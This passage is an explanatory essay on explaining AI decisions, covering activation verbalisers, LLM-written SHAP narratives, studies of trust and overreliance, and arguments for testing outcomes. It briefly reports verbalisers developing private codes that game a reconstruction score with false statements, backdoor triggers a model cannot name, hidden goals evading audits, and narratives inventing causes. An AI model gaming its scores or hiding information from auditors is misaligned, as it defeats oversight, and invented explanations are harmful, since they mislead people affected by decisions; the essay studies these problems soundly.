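Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial tests, where every true fact was known in advance. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. In an invented example, a verbaliser might write "the door is red" whenever the hero of a story is a doctor. The statement is false, but it improves the score because the reconstructor has learned to link it with doctors. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, most of the false phrases no longer improved the score.

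Denamganaï looked for private codes in the Qwen autoencoder and found little sign of them, because descriptions that another model had reworded worked almost as well as the originals. Results from the small artificial systems may therefore overstate this danger, at least for autoencoders whose training starts from ordinary English. Neither audit tested the autoencoders for Anthropic's much larger models.

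### Attempts to reduce false statements

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model instead of the verbaliser. While the model trains, small linear formulas try to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the training program minimises

language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the predictions matter. This pushes the model to store the chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. Afterwards, an auditor can fit a new linear formula, called a probe, to read a fact directly and check it against the description.

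In a test with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, about 44% of the words that a verbaliser reported from the text were right, compared with 6% without the extra training. A probe was considerably more reliable, rating a true word above a false one 95% of the time even when an adversary had edited the descriptions to include false words while keeping the reconstruction score high. Without the extra training, the probe did no better than chance.

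The remedy works only for facts that someone chose before training. A model can also store a fact without using it. For example, the loan formula receives the applicant's address as an input, and a probe could read the address perfectly, but the address never changes a decision.

In September 2026, Zhao, He and colleagues tried to improve the reader instead (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*). Their system first reconstructs the original text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only that text. An auditor can check whether an error was already in the reconstructed text or arose in the answer. The researchers generated several reconstructions for each activation and trained the system to prefer those that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

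They tested their system on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes. It invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while three earlier methods did so in 87% to 99%. However, it gave the correct name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the others. It had mostly learned to leave names out. This helps readers who might otherwise believe a false name, but not those who need the real one.

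The extra training had other drawbacks. The share of outputs that mostly repeated themselves rose from under 1% to 28% on the main test set. On the medical notes, accuracy about patients' sex fell from 96% to 70%, which a model could achieve without any information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues did not include natural language autoencoders in the comparison, so it does not show which approach produces less invented content. Their system is also designed to recover the text given to a model, not how the model processed it.

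### States that a model may be unable to put into words

A better verbaliser would not help with information that a model cannot express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, such as a code word that makes it approve any loan. A model may be unable to name its trigger even when researchers can detect it by analysing the activations. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model could be unable to name it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and say it has not obviously hindered their audits so far.

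Dingeto's experiments offer limited evidence that verbalisers leave out much of the information in an activation. When a probe and a verbaliser recovered the same share of the words in a text, about 80% of the probe's words were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbaliser's. This does not prove that the missing information was impossible to put into words, since a better-trained verbaliser might have expressed it.

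A description of an activation can have a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) and still omit something important. Suppose the activation contains one number for the topic of a text, which typically differs from its average by 3, and another for whether to refuse a loan, which typically differs by 0.3. The squares of these differences are 9 and 0.09, so a description that conveys the topic perfectly but omits the loan decision has an FVE of 9/9.09, or 99%. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that variance affects the model's behaviour.

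The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions contain. In the auditing experiment, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned the flaws in the scoring system. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the network produced descriptions that mentioned some of the resulting odd habits but not the flaws themselves.

Even a complete and accurate description of one activation covers only what the network has computed up to that point. When the network adds 36 and 59, the description might show that the answer is near 92 and ends in 5, but not how the network arrived at either fact or how it combines them. Researchers need attribution graphs or similar methods to trace those steps. If the descriptions don't mention a hidden goal, an auditor still cannot conclude that there is none. The goal might be at another layer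 or in the unexplained variance, or the model might be unable to put it into words.

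## How people use explanations, and the case for testing instead

Researchers can check a description of an activation by changing the network and watching its output. But a loan applicant who has been refused has only the wording of the bank's letter to go on when deciding whether to accept the refusal, fix a problem or appeal. Experiments have measured how people in this position use explanations, and the results support those who would rather test systems than explain them.

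### Turning scores into stories

Most applicants would not know what to do with "income: −0.4". In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn such output into prose explanations they call XAIstories, where XAI is short for explainable AI. Their program writes a prompt that describes the dataset, explains SHAP values, gives the model's prediction, and lists each input with its value and SHAP value. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to write a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences that covers the most important inputs and ends with a summary. For images, the prompt contains a counterfactual instead, such as that blurring one object changed the label.

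The stories add claims that are not in the numbers. In the loan example, the refused applicant's SHAP values, compared with the approved applicant, are −0.4 for income, −0.4 for missed payments and 0 for address. A language model might turn these into "Your income is too low to cover the repayments, and your missed payments suggest that you struggle to manage debt." The loan formula has no term for repayments or for managing debt. A lender might have these reasons for using income and missed payments as inputs, so the story presents a justification as if it were a cause.

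Martens and colleagues' own examples also add reasons that the underlying results don't contain. One story about a student who failed mathematics suggested that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics", although a SHAP value for health contains no information about focus. Another example involved a classifier that mistook a lighthouse for a missile until a cloud in the image was blurred. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch, but this test had shown only that the cloud mattered, not why. One loan story also said that the applicant owned a home, although the table listed them as renting.

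The stories helped people answer questions. In a survey, 68 members of the public acted as bank employees and answered four questions using a story and four using a SHAP plot.

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
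| Make a lending decision (counted as correct if it matched the model's) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The third difference could easily be due to chance, and the first is partly due to the survey's design. GPT-4 was instructed to end each story with a summary, so people who read a story had to recognise a summary they had just read, while people who saw a plot had to work one out. The survey also compared prose with a chart but not with a plain list, such as "low income counted most against this application". A list might have helped as much as the prose without adding any causes.

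Lay readers also found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, as did data scientists, who could see the SHAP values too, in 77.8%. This does not show that the stories were faithful, and five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. Only 38.9% of the data scientists said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% thought the stories would do this for the public.

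The image survey is more worrying. In it, 75.4% of people rated GPT-4's story at least as convincing as one they had written themselves. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 wrote its story without the counterfactual, and so had no evidence of what the classifier had used.

### How often the stories contradict the scores

*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to check such narratives automatically. A second language model extracts the narrative's claims about each input, including whether the input helped or hurt and where it ranked in importance. A program then compares these claims with the original SHAP table.

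Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied this method to 400 people for whom a trained model had predicted a bad outcome. They were German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law-school applicants. Five language models each explained the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the models correctly stated the direction of an input's influence.

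| Language model | All four datasets | German loans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% |

In 86% of the errors, the narrative gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. That sounds wrong to anyone who knows about banks, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. An applicant who opened an account because of such a narrative could have lowered their chances.

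These errors affected some groups more than others. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of experience was always favourable, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives gave the right direction for the most important input to 37% of women and 70% of men. Younger employees had the same problem. Telling the language model that they were older made no difference, which suggests it was reacting to their work history, not their age.

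When nothing in the SHAP table supported the bad outcome, some models generated a made-up reason. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class included the claim that the students' records showed "you've faced challenges in the past".

The two most expensive models made few such errors, and checking can remove many of those that remain. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, chosen because they were the worst of four sets; 31 had errors. A program reported which inputs each narrative had got wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the text. After repeated corrections, only 3 narratives still had errors. But when the researchers added a critic that suggested how to improve the flow of the prose, 25 to 28 narratives still had errors, mostly because the rewriting disturbed the inputs' order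 of importance.

A narrative that passes these checks matches its SHAP table, so it still has every weakness of SHAP, including reliance on a comparison that the reader may never see. The checks also miss causes that the narrative adds. For example, "Your poor health may be affecting your focus" passes as long as poor health counted against the student, whether or not it affected their focus. According to He and Martens, *How good is my story?* also tried to score such additions by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability, but this worked poorly when the additions appeared in a full paragraph. Even a better version would measure only plausibility, so it could miss false claims that sound likely.

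### Whether readers catch a model's mistakes

An accurate explanation might help a reader notice when the model has gone wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some could see the weight on each input, and others saw only the predicted price. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten New York apartments and were then tested on twelve more.

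People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than others did. The model's predictions for some unusual apartments were badly wrong, and people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartments' odd features.

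This is some evidence against Rudin's view that readable models help people find errors, but it does not refute it. The participants had no special knowledge and only a short time with each apartment. The doctors who found the harmful asthma term in the pneumonia model were experts who studied the whole model before anyone used it. Readability may help much more when people inspect a model in advance than when they use it case by case.

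Expertise alone is not enough, though. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written case histories and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Seeing an ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw a map of the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

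The researchers also deliberately built biased models, such as ones that relied on the patient's age. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The fault should have been visible in the maps, which highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them. The difference of about two points could have been due to chance. Ribeiro's students did notice the snow behind the wolves when LIME highlighted it, but they were judging the classifier, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

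### Better decisions or more agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations help people and models make better decisions together than either would alone. Some participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the law-school entrance exam. The researchers chose models about as accurate as the participants, because earlier studies had mostly used models more accurate than people.

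That choice matters because people can improve their results just by agreeing more often with a good model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and people accept 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They will be right on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%

of the questions. If an explanation makes them accept 10 percentage points more of both kinds of answer, the figure becomes

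0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

The explanation appears to help, but people now catch fewer of the model's mistakes, and they would have been right 80% of the time by always agreeing with the model.

Bansal's team found that people benefited from the model's advice, but explanations did not add to the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

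*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. However, an average over such varied tasks can hide cases in which explanations work well.

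*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. They made little difference on easy mazes. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

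This would account for many of the disappointing results. A path drawn through a maze lets someone verify the answer by checking whether it crosses a wall. A SHAP value of −0.4 for income shows how income moved the score, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. CW-Net's concept scores were easier to check, since a viewer could compare "approaching stopped vehicle" with the road ahead, and participants who saw them predicted the car's behaviour better.

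### Explanations with no content

If explanations mainly increase agreement, they may work even when they give no information. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported an experiment in which someone asked people at a photocopier if they could go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed if the person said only that they had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Psychologists call this a placebic reason, because it is phrased as a reason but explains nothing.

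The effect disappeared when the request was for 20 pages. Then 24% of people agreed whether they were given no reason or an empty one, and 42% agreed when given a real one. The experiment had only 120 people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They showed 30 people a program that recommended meals and gave them a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one. Thirty people in three groups are too few to establish that the effects were equal, and a bad meal does much less harm than a refused loan. Still, the study shows why researchers who measure trust need a group that gets an empty explanation. Without one, they can't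 tell whether people trusted the system because of the information in the explanation or merely because they were given one.

### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a study by researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin. 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

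On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. A general description of the system therefore discouraged appeals almost as much as an explanation of the participant's own case.

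The researchers think explanations build trust mainly by making people feel respected. In their analysis, respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that by explaining a decision, the court shows that it respects people's need to understand it.

The three groups received different kinds of explanation, but the study did not vary whether the explanations were true, so it cannot show whether a false one would have raised trust just as much. Participants also had no real case, legal costs or lawyer to advise them, so their stated intentions may differ from what they would do.

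The fall in appeals is good only if the people who give up would have lost anyway. To find out, researchers could write some cases with correct rulings and some with wrong ones, then give participants a true explanation, a plausible but false one, an empty one or none. A useful explanation would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. If a false explanation reduced both kinds of appeal, courts could use it to protect their mistakes from being challenged, perhaps without meaning to.

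### The case for testing outcomes

Peter Norvig, when he was Google's research director, argued that an explanation is the wrong place to look for bias. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his example of a loan applicant who is told they did not have enough collateral. That might be the true reason, or the decision might have depended on the colour of the applicant's skin, and the applicant cannot tell which. But examining decisions "over a wide variety of cases" can reveal a bias that no single decision shows.

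Suppose 2,000 people with the same income, debts and collateral apply for a loan, 1,000 from each of two ethnic groups. If the bank refuses 300 people from one group and 100 from the other, something is wrong, even if every refusal letter gives a believable reason. Norvig noted that people often make a decision first and produce an explanation afterwards, so asking a human lender to explain would not necessarily help. He still thought explanations were good to have, as long as there were other checks.

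In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that diagnostic models should be judged as drugs are, by evidence that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. London also argues that insisting on an explanation could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate model and harm patients.

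Medicine has also had convincing explanations that proved disastrous. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors reasoned that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, and the reasoning was shown to be wrong only when American researchers ran a large trial and counted deaths. In the trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

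In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) make a related case against legal duties to explain. They object that post-hoc explanations are a poor guide to what to do next, because the same decision can have several. They also call the methods "insincere-by-design", because the reason a method produces after a decision may have played no part in it. People judge whether someone deserves blame partly by the person's actual reasons for acting, and an invented reason cannot support such a judgement.

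These objections are strongest against narratives like GPT-4o mini's. They are weaker against a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can confirm by running it, although a single decision may have several counterfactuals. Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models where these are suitable, and they want lawmakers to admit that such models are sometimes less accurate. They do not conclude that testing is enough, but in a 2021 article on health care with Sara Gerke and Theodoros Evgeniou, they came closer to London's view and urged regulators to rely on well-designed clinical trials.

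### What tests can miss

A test covers only the cases in it. If a model handles n independent test cases without a serious failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 flawless tests, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A bank that makes a million decisions a year could then make 1,000 serious errors. Even this calculation assumes that future applicants resemble those in the test, and it fails if a recession changes who applies or if people learn to exploit the model.

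The pneumonia model shows a more basic problem with testing. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its low risk estimates for patients with asthma, because those patients had also received intensive treatment. The only test that would have revealed the danger was a trial in which the model decided who went home, and that would have harmed patients with asthma. Doctors found the problem without such a trial because they could read the model.

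London's comparison with drugs is therefore strongest where a proper trial is possible. Doctors can compare two treatments and count the deaths. Banks rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and courts often have no independent record of what the right ruling was. Someone also has to choose what a test measures. The central finding of the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, was that evaluations had not yet measured what matters most to the people the system serves. The review found plenty of evidence on efficiency and task performance but too little on fairness, on whether people understand what happens to them, and on whether the effects differ between groups.

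### What a refused person is owed

A good test result does little to help someone who thinks the decision in their own case was wrong. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, a refused applicant still does not know whether they are among the other 5%.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a court's decision. Letting them do so helps correct errors and respects their dignity, whether as people capable of reasoning or as members of a community. The same distinction applies to the refused loan.

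Explanations help correct errors because a loan applicant knows things that someone testing the loan formula does not. If the applicant's file lists missed payments by someone else with the same name, no test of the formula will reveal the error, because the formula is working correctly on the wrong data. But an applicant who is told that missed payments counted against them can reply that they have never missed one. If a fluent but inaccurate letter gave their income as the reason instead, they would check the wrong entry in their file, and the bank might never discover its mistake.

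The bank owes the applicant an answer as a matter of dignity, even when its decision was right, because it is using its power over them and should be prepared to account for it. The UK adults in the court study seem to have responded to something like this when explanations made them feel respected. But a person who feels respected because of a false explanation has been deceived, even if their trust rises. The bank can meet its obligation only if it has checked the explanation against the model.
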